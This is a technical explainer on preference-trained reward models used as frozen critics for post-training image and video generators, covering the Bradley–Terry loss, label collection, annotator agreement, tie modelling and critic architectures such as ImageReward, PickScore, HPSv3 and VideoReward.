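# Learned Reward Models as Frozen Preference Critics for Image and Video Generation

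## What a preference critic is and how it fits into training a generator

A preference critic is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image or video made for that prompt, and returns a number estimating how much people would like the result. Researchers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model marks the better of two outputs. They then freeze the critic, so its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stop changing, and use its scores to train the generator, a second network that makes the images or videos. Most papers call the critic a reward model. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation.

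### Why imitation falls short

In pre-training, a generator learns to imitate a very large collection of images or videos paired with text, mostly from the web, including the bad examples. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Video Generation Models* that such a model fits the likelihood of its data, while users want something useful to them. It therefore tends to reproduce the average web video, including motion blur and static scenes. For still images, Xu and colleagues list wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs and styles that few people like, which they attribute partly to training text that does not resemble what users type.

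Post-training is the shorter phase that follows, and it aims to shift the generator towards outputs people want. Nobody can write "more beautiful" or "better composed" as a formula. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* and, as others do, use a proxy, something measurable that they hope tracks the real aim. A preference critic is a proxy learned from people's choices.

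Training uses a critic instead of live human judges mostly because it needs so many judgements. McAllister and colleagues generate 432 pairs of images in each round and train for up to 1,000 rounds, so a single run can need 864,000 scores. They also tried a run without a critic, in which one of the authors compared 3,200 fresh pairs in about four hours as training went on. At that pace, 432,000 pairs would take 540 hours. The small run visibly changed the images over its 50 rounds, although the evidence is a handful of sample pictures and one person's taste. Live human judgement is therefore possible when the training method needs few comparisons, but impractical for runs of the usual size and for the many runs that go into tuning a method.

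### From noise to a picture

The prompt is the text that describes what the generator should make. Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models, both of which gradually turn random noise into a picture. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) treat the two as versions of one idea, which is to define a process that turns data into noise and then learn the reverse process.

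The flow version is the easier one to follow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, use a common form, rectified flow, in which the noisy picture at time t is a straight mixture:

(1 − t) × image + t × noise

At t = 0 the picture is clean and at t = 1 it is pure noise. During training, the network receives the mixture of the two, the time and the prompt, and learns to output the velocity, which is noise minus image. For example, if a pixel has an image value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, then at t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture recovers the clean pixel: 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

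The generator starts a new image from only noise and a prompt, with no original to recover. Many images are compatible with almost pure noise, so the network's best prediction at first is their average, which is a blur. The sampling program therefore takes a short step towards that prediction, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner image, and repeats. McAllister and colleagues use 40 steps. The broad layout settles in the early steps, and the fine detail settles in the late ones.

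Large models usually do this on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. In video the latent covers time as well as space. (Some video generators instead produce a clip piece by piece, the way a language model produces words, but Li and colleagues note that recent post-training work centres on diffusion.)

The critic usually scores only the finished output, but training has to change what the network does at each generation step. Training methods differ largely in how they use that single score to adjust the steps that produced the output.

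### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair is two outputs, usually for the same prompt, with a label marking which is better. The label doesn't show how much better, but the critic has to return a number for a single output. The standard way to learn such numbers from these labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for the results of paired comparisons.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose each output has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together. With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times in four. A network's raw output can be negative, so let the strength be exp(score), where exp is the exponential function and always positive. If A scores a and B scores b, then

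P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

The symbol σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the critic's weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

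loss = −log σ(score of preferred output − score of other output)

Suppose the critic scores the image people preferred at 1.2 and the other at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the preference probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss, using the natural logarithm, is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If people had preferred the second image, their choice would have had a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17.

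The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same result as 1.2 and 0.4, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and scores from different critics cannot be compared directly. If both outputs in every training pair come from the same prompt, the labels also do not determine how scores compare across prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every output for "a red bicycle" would leave the loss unchanged. The difference reflects how often people choose one output over the other, which does not show how much better it is. If seven in ten people choose A, the best-fitting difference is log(7/3), about 0.85, whether A is slightly better in a way most people notice or much better in a way that three in ten dislike.

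The loss also determines how much each pair changes the critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weight on each pair's correction as 1 − σ(gap) and describes it as largest when the two scores are similar, which is true only among pairs the critic already ranks correctly. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, falls towards 0 as the critic becomes confidently right, and rises towards 1 as the critic becomes confidently wrong. A mislabelled pair can therefore cause a large change in a critic that had ranked it correctly.

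### The objective the generator trains on

With the critic in hand, most methods start from the same goal. In the notation of Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, slightly simplified, the generator should maximise

E[ r(x, c) ] − β × KL( p(x | c) ‖ p₀(x | c) )

Here c is a prompt from the training set and x is an output the generator makes for it. The critic's score is r(x, c), and E means the average over prompts and outputs. The generator being trained is p, and p(x | c) is the probability that it produces x when given c. The reference model p₀ is a frozen copy of the generator from the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(x | c) / p₀(x | c)) over outputs from the trained generator. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained one produces more outputs that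 the reference model would rarely make. The researcher chooses the number β, which sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Lai and colleagues give an exact solution to this problem for a fixed critic. The best generator produces each output with probability proportional to p₀(x | c) × exp(r(x, c) / β). If the reference model makes the earlier images, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, equally often, then with β = 1 the ideal trained generator makes the first about 2.2 times as often as the second. With β = 10 the ratio is 1.08, and with β = 0.1 it is nearly 3,000. A large β is safe but improves the critic's score little. Lai and colleagues warn that a small β reduces variety, can make training unstable, and encourages reward hacking, where the critic's score rises while quality as people judge it stalls or falls.

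Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the solution, so the arbitrary zero of Bradley–Terry scores does not matter. Doubling all the scores, however, has the same effect as halving β. An output that the reference model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, so the objective only shifts probability among outputs the generator can already make.

Training does not always follow the full formula. McAllister and colleagues turn off the KL penalty in their main experiments, because it can hide differences between training algorithms, and maximise only the score.

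### What freezing buys and what it costs

A frozen critic gives the same prompt and output the same score throughout training, so a rising average means that the outputs have changed, not the critic. Researchers can also run two training algorithms against one critic and compare the curves, as McAllister and colleagues do. Scoring takes little compute, since a basic critic needs only one pass through its network per output. No one has to update the critic or collect new labels for it while the generator trains.

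A frozen critic cannot learn from mistakes the generator had not yet made when the labels were collected. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *CoRe*, using Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open video generator. They trained a critic on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, froze it, and trained the generator to raise the critic's score, with an extra loss on real videos to keep the generator stable. Over 1,000 steps the average score rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but an automatic measure of motion in the videos fell from 68.06 to 27.78, and one of image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. The generator's outputs also clustered in a region where the critic gave high scores regardless of quality. Without the extra loss, blur appeared around step 15 and the videos had collapsed by step 100.

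This is a harsh case. The critic scored latents directly instead of finished video, which the paper gives as a reason the failure was so fast. The critic also shared part of its network with the generator, so only its scoring layers were strictly frozen. Critics that score decoded pictures should take longer to fail. But the same mechanism applies to any critic, because it is trained on a limited set of outputs, and training pushes the generator towards whatever scores well, including outputs unlike any in that set.

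A frozen critic also becomes outdated as generators improve. Liu and colleagues argue that critics trained on clips from early video generators miss fine detail and long movements in clips from newer ones, and penalize glitches that newer generators mostly no longer produce. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend collecting preference pairs from models similar to the one that will be trained.

The alternative is to keep updating the critic. CoRe updates the critic's scoring layers ten times on fresh outputs for every update of the generator. It also trains them on pairs of better and worse real videos so that the critic doesn't merely learn to tell real from generated. After 600 steps, the movement measure was 86.72, well above where it started, but image quality was 64.40, about the same as with the frozen critic. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) similarly alternates between updating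 the critic and the generator for still images. Because the critic changes during training in both methods, a rising score is only weak evidence that the generator has improved.

### Four uses, and another meaning of "critic"

A frozen critic can enter the work in four places:

- It can label pairs: the generator makes several outputs for a prompt, the critic's scores pick a winner and a loser, and the generator trains on the resulting pairs.
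- It can reward rollouts, which are outputs sampled from the current generator during reinforcement learning, so that training makes high-scoring ones more likely.
- It can supply gradients, because a critic is itself a neural network and calculus can show which small changes to an image would raise its score, and from there which changes to the generator's weights would.
- It can choose among samples after training, as when Xu and colleagues generate 64 images for a prompt and keep the one with the top score, which leaves the generator's weights alone.

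The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic algorithms, the critic is a value network, which estimates partway through a task how much reward the current policy (the model under training) is likely to collect by the end. The algorithm uses this estimate to make its updates less noisy. The value network has to keep learning during the run because the policy keeps changing. A preference critic supplies the reward that a value network predicts. Lambert compares it to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which also supplies rewards, except that a preference critic is shaped by people's preferences. A training run can use both networks, or a frozen preference critic without a value network.

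## Collecting the preference labels

A critic can only learn what its labels contain, and whoever collects them has to choose the prompts, the generators that supply the outputs, the judges, the criteria, and the form of the judgments. Four collections cover most of the approaches in use. Xu and colleagues hired trained annotators for ImageReward. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) logged the choices people made while generating images in a web app. Liu and colleagues hired professional annotators to compare videos for their critic, VideoReward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic on votes from Arena, a public website where people compare AI models.

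| Collection | Outputs from | Judges | What they give | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Stable Diffusion | Trained annotators | A ranking of 4 to 9 images, with ties | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic | Stable Diffusion variants | The users who wrote the prompts | A, B or tie | 583,747 training examples, 37,523 prompts |
| VideoReward | 12 video generators | Professional annotators, three per pair | A, B or tie on three dimensions, plus 1–5 scores | 182,000 pairs, 16,000 prompts |
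| Arena | Over 100 image generators | Visitors to the website | One overall vote | About 5 million votes, April 2025 to June 2026 |

### Prompts and generators

Xu and colleagues started with 1.8 million prompts from real users. To avoid the many near-duplicates in a random sample, they turned each prompt into a vector representing its meaning, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours, and favoured prompts with more neighbours not yet picked. This gave 10,000 varied prompts, of which 8,878 remained after annotation, though people and art still account for about 65% of them. Liu and colleagues gathered prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, and had language models expand and rewrite them.

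Users of a live website supply its prompts, but some of them are useless. Arena analysed over 4 million image prompts and found that about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic pictures and about 15% were too poor to use. Some users had asked for a one-page résumé or a video, and one had typed only "Random sfw". Once Arena removed the poor prompts, strong generators' scores rose and weak ones' fell. Votes on a prompt with no sensible picture are close to random, so they pull every generator's score towards the middle. Training a critic on these votes would shrink the gaps between its scores in the same way.

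The choice of generators determines how hard the comparisons are. Liu and colleagues always pair videos from two different generators. Pick-a-Pic also pairs images from a single generator run at different guidance scales, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. During training, a critic mostly has to compare outputs of one generator. These tend to be close in quality, and people agree least on close pairs. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found lower agreement between annotators when the two generators were similarly good. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added 57,759 high-quality photographs to the outputs of 16 generators, to train the critic on images better than any generator then produced.

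### Who judges, and by what standard

Xu and colleagues recruited annotators through an annotation company. Candidates studied a written guide and took a test, and those who agreed too little with the researchers or with the other annotators were not hired. Inspectors then checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. The work took two months.

When criteria conflict, the guide usually ranks fidelity and harmlessness above a close match to the prompt. Fidelity means that the image is free of errors, such as a Spider-Man with extra legs. The ImageReward labels therefore reflect the researchers' priorities as well as the annotators' taste. The annotators worked partly from Chinese machine translations of the prompts and were advised to search the web for artists they didn't know.

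In Pick-a-Pic, the people who write the prompts also judge the results, so they know what they hoped to see. This gives the researchers less control, so Kirstain and colleagues made users log in, banned those who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app, and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time.

The researchers also measured how much the user's private knowledge matters. Their friends and colleagues looked at users' prompts and images and tried to predict the users' choices. They scored 68.0%, while random guessing scored 56.8% because ties earn half credit. PickScore, the critic trained on the collection, scored 70.5%. The paper calls this superhuman, but the people PickScore beat didn't know what the user had in mind, and the gap is only about a dozen of the 500 test examples.

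Arena's *How It Works* describes a similar arrangement in which the voter types a prompt, sees the outputs of two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models they were. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training. They still found that a critic trained on these votes captures general appeal but largely fails to detect when an image lacks an object named in the prompt. Voters choose the image they prefer overall, and a missing object rarely determines that choice.

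Separate verdicts on separate dimensions are one remedy. Liu and colleagues ask for three:

- Visual quality covers what a still frame would show, such as sharpness, detail and plausible content.
- Motion quality covers stability between frames, physically reasonable movement, and whether anything moves much at all.
- Text alignment covers whether the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt.

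Three annotators judge each pair, and a reviewer decides when they disagree. A video that looks better but moves worse gets a win for appearance and a loss for motion, a conflict that a single overall vote would hide. *Z-Reward* (2026) uses four dimensions for still images: text alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility.

### Ranking, choosing or rating

Ranking several images at once produces many preference pairs. In Xu and colleagues' interface, annotators first rate each image from 1 to 7, then drag all the images for a prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. Nine images form 36 pairs, at least four of which must be ties because there are only five slots. The collection averages about 15 usable pairs per prompt. The labels for a prompt depend on each other, since putting one image in the wrong slot can flip several of them.

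Ratings can be collected one output at a time, but they are coarse. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators give both ratings and pairwise choices, then trained critics on each with increasing amounts of data. The critic trained on pairs was more accurate at every dataset size. On newer videos, with ties excluded, it reached 73.5% accuracy on motion quality, compared with 65.6% for the critic trained on ratings. The two were nearly equal on text alignment, at 71.6% and 71.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairs to the fact that annotators who give two videos the same score can often still say which is better.

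*Z-Reward* keeps ratings but allows half-points, and its annotators can compare images for the same prompt while adjusting their scores. The critic is later given one image at a time, so it can't make these comparisons. It also can't be given the annotators' illustrated guide, whose example images would take up about 307,000 tokens, the units into which the model's input is divided.

Ratings may work better when judges disagree. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Human Sense* that as the share of disputed videos grew, critics trained on pairs lost more accuracy than critics trained on ratings. This need not contradict Liu and colleagues, who had a reviewer settle disputes. In Zhai and colleagues' data, four people rated each video separately, so the pairs presumably come from comparing ratings, and an error in either rating can reverse the label. Direct comparison still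 looks like the better choice when there is money to resolve disagreements.

A tie option matters because a forced choice between two equally good outputs produces a random label. Kirstain and colleagues tried showing four images without a tie option, two images without one, and two images with one. Showing two images with a tie option gave the best agreement between judges and kept users most engaged. Ties are also common. In Liu and colleagues' test set, random scores matched 59% of the motion labels when ties counted. That is possible only if nearly every pair was predicted to be a tie, so annotators must have seen no clear winner on motion in about 59% of pairs.

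### How far people agree, and what a critic can reach

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs from 40 prompts. Researchers agreed with each other on 71.2% of pairs and annotators agreed with each other on 65.3%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

These figures limit how accurate a critic can be, though the limit is not the agreement rate itself. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular image in a pair. Two people picked at random agree with probability

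q² + (1 − q)²

A perfect critic always chooses the more popular image, so its chance of matching a random person's label is q, the share of people who prefer that image. If q were the same for every pair, 65.3% agreement between two annotators would mean q = 0.777, and the perfect critic would score about 78%. At the other extreme, everyone would agree on 30.6% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the perfect critic would score 0.306 + 0.694 × 0.5 = 65.3%. The highest possible accuracy on labels like these is therefore between 65% and 78%, assuming the annotators are interchangeable and judge independently.

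ImageReward's critic scored 65.1% on its test set. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether that is close to the ceiling, the highest score a critic could achieve, or 13 points below it. The ceiling was probably higher on this test set because the labels came from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers. The calculation also shows that a critic can beat the rate at which two people agree simply by learning the majority taste.

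Collecting several judgements per pair raises the achievable level of agreement. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the annotators' majority choice agreed with a researcher 73.4% of the time, against 65.3% for a single annotator. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because a single annotator agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time in the same comparison. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since a person should agree with the majority at least as often as with another individual.

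Agreement rates from different collections aren't comparable unless the pairs and the labeling rules match. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 image pairs, and any two who both chose a winner agreed 83.8% of the time. But annotators could also call a tie, so that figure leaves out many of the hard pairs. With ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

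Ma and colleagues filter their labels much more strictly. Their annotators had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs before starting, and 9 to 19 of them judged each pair. Average agreement was 76.5%, against 59.9% for the older dataset that theirs extends. Of the pairs these annotators judged, only those where confidence in the winner exceeded 95% were used to train the critic. This filtering gives clean labels but removes most of the close calls, and a critic that scores well on clear cases may still be poor at ranking two similar outputs from one generator.

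### Letting a model do the labelling

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so some labels come from another model or from the way researchers construct a pair, for example by damaging a good video. *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VideoPrefer, a set of 135,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text. The researchers took 14,000 prompts, mostly written by users for video generators, and assembled four videos for each. For prompts taken from captions of real footage, one of the four was the real clip. GPT-4V gave every video a score from 1 to 5 for following the prompt and another for quality, and the researchers derived the preferences from the differences between scores.

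Before relying on GPT-4V, Wu and colleagues tested it and six other models on videos that people had already judged. GPT-4V matched the human labels 69.65% of the time, followed by Gemini Pro Vision at 64.71%. LLaVA 1.6 was the weakest at 53.20%, barely above chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is a reliable annotator, noting that qualified people agree with each other about 70% of the time.

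The check is weaker than that suggests. The 70% comes from other papers and other material, so it is not a human score on the same videos. The test also covered only how well a video matches its text, so the quality scores remain unchecked. A single model is likely to repeat its errors across thousands of pairs, whereas different people's errors partly cancel out.

There is some indirect support for using AI labels. A critic trained only on the GPT-4V labels averaged 66.4% accuracy on three sets of human judgements, against 65.8% for one trained on existing human labels and 67.5% for one trained on both. These figures do not measure whether AI labels also produce better generators. They are also little evidence of how well current models annotate, because GPT-4V and the video generators in the study are from 2024.

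### Cleaning the labels

Zhai and colleagues combine human and model labels in a method they call elite-guided preference calibration. It starts from Video-Bench, a collection in which four people independently rated each of 8,799 videos on up to nine dimensions, and works as follows:

1. Split the videos by agreement. A video counts as reliable if all four ratings are the same, or if one differs from the most common rating by no more than one point. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 pass, while 4, 4, 4, 2 and 4, 4, 3, 3 fail.
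2. Train a model, the "elite scorer", to predict the human rating from the video and prompt, using only the reliable videos.
3. Run the scorer on the disputed videos and replace their human ratings with its predictions, discarding low-scoring outliers.
4. Merge the two groups and train the critic on the result.

The split shows how much disagreement an ordinary collection contains. Of the 1,638 videos, 471 (28.8%) failed the test on whether the action matched the prompt, and 703 (42.9%) failed it on motion quality.

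With ties left out, calibration raised the critic's accuracy from 80.30% to 83.33% on action and from 86.36% to 87.88% on motion. The size of this benefit is very uncertain, because the test had only 100 pairs. The percentages fit 66 pairs with a clear winner, so the gains amount to two pairs on action and one on motion. In the same experiment, reliable labels beat unfiltered ones by about 4.5 points on both dimensions when the number of videos was equal, but the full unfiltered set did slightly better than the smaller reliable one. Discarding disputed videos therefore had little or no net benefit, which is the argument for relabelling them instead.

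Relabelling can erase real differences in preference. Four people who split evenly between 3 and 4 may be careless, or they may want different things from a video. The method treats both cases as noise and replaces their ratings with the prediction of a model trained only on videos whose raters agreed.

Ban and colleagues' results also favour quantity, on a far larger scale. They took versions of their critic saved after about 10,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 5.6 million votes, and used each, with the same additional rewards, to train an image generator. The trained generators beat the original in 53.7%, 60.7%, 61.1% and 64.2% of comparisons, as judged by the AI model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the gain came within the first 100,000 votes. However, the versions also differ in training time. Each update used about 1,000 votes, so the first version had been updated only ten times.

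### How labels go stale

Preference labels become less useful as generators improve. Liu and colleagues measured this effect with VideoScore, a critic trained on clips that came mostly from early generators and lasted one to three seconds. On a test set of similarly old, short clips, it picked the video people preferred 71.7% of the time. On clips of four to six seconds from 12 newer generators, it scored 50.2%, no better than random scores. VisionReward, whose training data included some more recent generators, fell only from 72.4% to 67.6%. VideoReward, Liu and colleagues' own critic, scored 72.9% on the old clips and 73.6% on the new ones. They built the newer test themselves, using the same rating dimensions as their training labels, which probably helps VideoReward but doesn't explain why VideoScore dropped to chance.

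VideoReward's labels are ageing too, since its 12 generators date from June 2023 to September 2024. Ma and colleagues make the same complaint about the image collection they extended, whose newest generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0. Arena has an advantage because new generators keep joining and visitors keep voting on them. But a frozen critic doesn't change as votes come in, so someone has to train a replacement on the newer votes to benefit from them.

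## Training a critic that returns a score

A critic has to recognise what is in a picture before it can predict which picture people will prefer, and even a million comparisons are too few to teach a network both. Every critic in this section therefore starts from a backbone, a network already trained to relate images to text on a very large collection of the two. The backbone turns the prompt and the image into lists of numbers called features, and a much smaller network called the head usually turns those features into a score. Training on preference pairs then adjusts the head and some or all of the backbone.

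| Critic | Backbone | Where the score comes from | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | A small network on joint image and text features | About 130,000 |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP-H | The match between a text vector and an image vector | 583,747 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | The same | About 800,000 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B | A small network that outputs a mean and a spread | 1.5 million |
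| VideoReward (2025) | Qwen2-VL-2B | A linear layer, applied at three points in the input | 182,000 |
| Arena critic (2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | A linear layer, applied at the end of the input | About 5 million |

### The image-text encoders of 2023

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Cross-attention combines their features by letting each word draw on the parts of the image relevant to it. A multilayer perceptron, a short stack of simple layers, then reduces the combined features to one number. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss over every untied pair in each annotator's ranking.

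The critic fitted its training pairs quickly and then overfitted, picking up quirks of those pairs and becoming less accurate on new ones. To counter this, Xu and colleagues kept part of the backbone fixed while the rest trained. Of the combinations of settings they tried, accuracy was highest with 70% of the transformer layers fixed, a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 64. The resulting critic agreed with annotators on 65.1% of test pairs, compared with 57.8% for unmodified BLIP, which scored each image by how similar its features were to those of the prompt.

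The choice of backbone mattered more than the amount of data. The BLIP critic reached 63.1% with labels for only 1,000 prompts, while a critic built on CLIP, another image-text model, reached 63.0% with 8,000. Increasing the BLIP critic's training data from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 added about two points. Xu and colleagues suggest that cross-attention explains part of BLIP's advantage, since CLIP encodes the text and the image separately.

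Kirstain and colleagues nevertheless chose CLIP for PickScore, and kept its way of scoring. CLIP turns the prompt into one vector and the image into another, and its original training on captioned images made matching vectors point in similar directions. The score is

score = T × (text vector · image vector)

where the dot is the inner product, which is larger the better the two vectors line up, and T is a learned constant that stretches the scale. Suppose T is 100 and two images have inner products of 0.23 and 0.22 with the prompt. Their scores differ by 1, so the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the first is 0.73. There is no separate head, and training simply moves the vectors so that images people like line up better with their prompts.

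The loss is the KL divergence between the target and predicted probabilities, where the target is 1 and 0 for a clear choice and 0.5 and 0.5 for a tie. Ma and colleagues show that for clear choices this is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. For ties, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Kirstain and colleagues also weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, so that users who made dozens of choices on one prompt would not dominate. They tried treating images for other prompts in the batch as additional losers, but this made the critic less accurate.

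Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, slightly less than one pass through the data, and the researchers kept the saved version that did best on validation pairs. Accuracy on the test set rose from 60.8% for unmodified CLIP to 70.5% for PickScore. When the two disagreed, PickScore often gave the prettier image the higher score, sometimes even though that image matched the prompt less closely.

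HPSv2 applied the same approach to a larger collection. These encoders are old for this field, but they are small and fast, and PickScore is still used. In 2026, Ban and colleagues trained generators against it alongside their own, much larger critic.

### Moving to vision-language models

A VLM cuts an image into patches, converts them into tokens, and processes them in one sequence with the text tokens. Its last stage normally predicts the next word. To make a critic, researchers replace that stage with a head that outputs a number. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 this way from Qwen2-VL-7B, training all of its roughly 7 billion parameters for two passes over 1.5 million pairs. They used 48 GPUs and resized the images to about 448 × 448 pixels.

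A VLM is not always more accurate than CLIP. When Ma and colleagues trained several backbones on the same data, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was less accurate than CLIP on three of four test sets. The 7-billion-parameter version was more accurate than both on all four. On the test set from their own collection, it reached 76.9%, against 66.3% for the smaller VLM and 63.5% for CLIP.

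Another of their experiments suggests that the backbone deserves only part of the credit. They trained HPSv3's network on each of three older collections alone, which allows a comparison with the critics originally trained on them:

| Test set | Original 2023 critic | HPSv3's network, same collection | HPSv3, full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
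| HPSv2's collection | 83.3% | 82.3% | 85.4% |

A large backbone seems worth using mainly when there is enough varied data to train it on. On the old data, a far larger network gained almost nothing and once did worse. The improvement came when the training data also grew broader, with newer generators, real photographs and choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney. The 13-point lead over CLIP on the newest test set probably overstates the benefit of the larger backbone. The CLIP critic used for comparison scored only 63.9% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, even though its training data included 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. PickScore, also built on CLIP, had reached 70.5%. The training settings presumably suited the large VLM better.

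HPSv3 also changes the loss. Its head outputs two numbers per image, a mean and a spread, which together describe a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single one. The probability that image A beats image B is then the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both curves:

P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(a − b), with a and b drawn from the two curves

If the means differ by 2 and the spreads are close to zero, the probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred is 0.88. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, it falls to 0.73. The wider curves also reduce the penalty for a label that favours the lower-scoring image, from 2.13 to 1.29. The critic can therefore assign a wide spread to images on which the labels conflict, so that those labels affect its other scores less.

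This raised accuracy slightly over the ordinary loss on the same backbone, by 0.1 to 0.7 points on three test sets and by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic. *TryOnReward* (2026), which describes a critic for pictures of people digitally dressed in chosen clothes, applies the same loss separately to each dimension of quality, so an image can have a confident score on one dimension and an uncertain one on another.

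### Pairs against ratings

For VideoReward, Liu and colleagues used the small Qwen2-VL-2B and tested the design choices one at a time. They trained the vision part in full but adapted the language part with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. ImageReward's fixed layers similarly limit how much of the backbone can change during training on a modest set of labels.

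Their first comparison was between the Bradley–Terry loss and regression. A regression critic learns to reproduce the annotator's rating of each video, from 1 to 5, by minimising

loss = (score − rating)²

As the previous section described, the pairwise critic was more accurate than the critic that returns a score at every dataset size. On newer videos, its lead was large on motion quality, 3.5 points on visual quality, and small on text alignment. It also matched annotators' overall verdicts more often, at 72.6% against 70.2%. On old, short clips, both critics were about 71% accurate.

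When an annotator rates two videos equally but prefers one, regression trains the critic to give both the same score, while the pairwise loss still trains it to score the preferred one higher. Pairwise training is also less affected by how strict each annotator is, because a strict annotator rates both videos lower but still prefers the same one.

Regression has the advantage, which this accuracy test doesn't measure, that a 4 for one prompt is supposed to be as good as a 4 for another. Bradley–Terry scores trained on pairs from the same prompt aren't guaranteed to be comparable across prompts. However, most training methods need to rank several outputs for one prompt, and the evidence favours pairs for that.

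### Making room for ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Liu and colleagues found that a critic trained with it often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators considered equal. Training a generator with such a critic would reward the generator for differences that people don't care about.

They switched to a 1967 extension of the model with three possible outcomes. If videos A and B have scores a and b, then

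P(A preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ exp(b))

P(B preferred) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + θ exp(a))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The constant θ, which must be greater than 1, sets how common ties are. As θ approaches 1, the probability of a tie goes to zero and the model reduces to the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5 by experiment.

With θ = 5 and equal scores, the probability of a tie is 0.67, and each video has a 0.17 chance of winning. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the probabilities are 0.60 for A, 0.38 for a tie and 0.03 for B. The ordinary model would give A a 0.88 chance of winning with the same gap. A wins more than half the time only if its lead exceeds log 5, or about 1.6.

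Training again minimises the negative log probability of the recorded verdict. The loss for a tie is 0.41 when the scores are equal and 0.98 when they differ by 2, so every tie label pulls the two scores together. A clear win pushes them apart, and the gap must be larger than in the ordinary model before the loss becomes small.

The effect appears when the test includes ties. The researchers score a critic on such a test by trying every threshold below which a gap between two scores counts as a tie, then keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy. On motion quality, the ordinary critic got 59.4% of these three-way verdicts right, hardly better than the 59.1% for random scores, while the critic with a tie outcome got 64.6%. On visual quality, the tie outcome raised accuracy from 52.3% to 60.5%.

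The tie model made little difference on pairs with a clear winner. Overall accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy on visual quality and motion quality fell by about 1 point each. The tie model's main benefit is therefore that small differences in quality produce small differences in score. PickScore's target of 0.5 and 0.5 for ties also pulls the scores of tied outputs together, but its model has no separate tie probability, so predicting a tie requires a threshold chosen afterwards.

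### Separate scores for looks, motion and text

VideoReward returns separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Liu and colleagues found that if all three are computed from the features at the last token of the input, after the video and the prompt, the same video can receive different visual-quality scores with different prompts. This problem, which they call context leakage, arises because those features combine information from both the video and the prompt.

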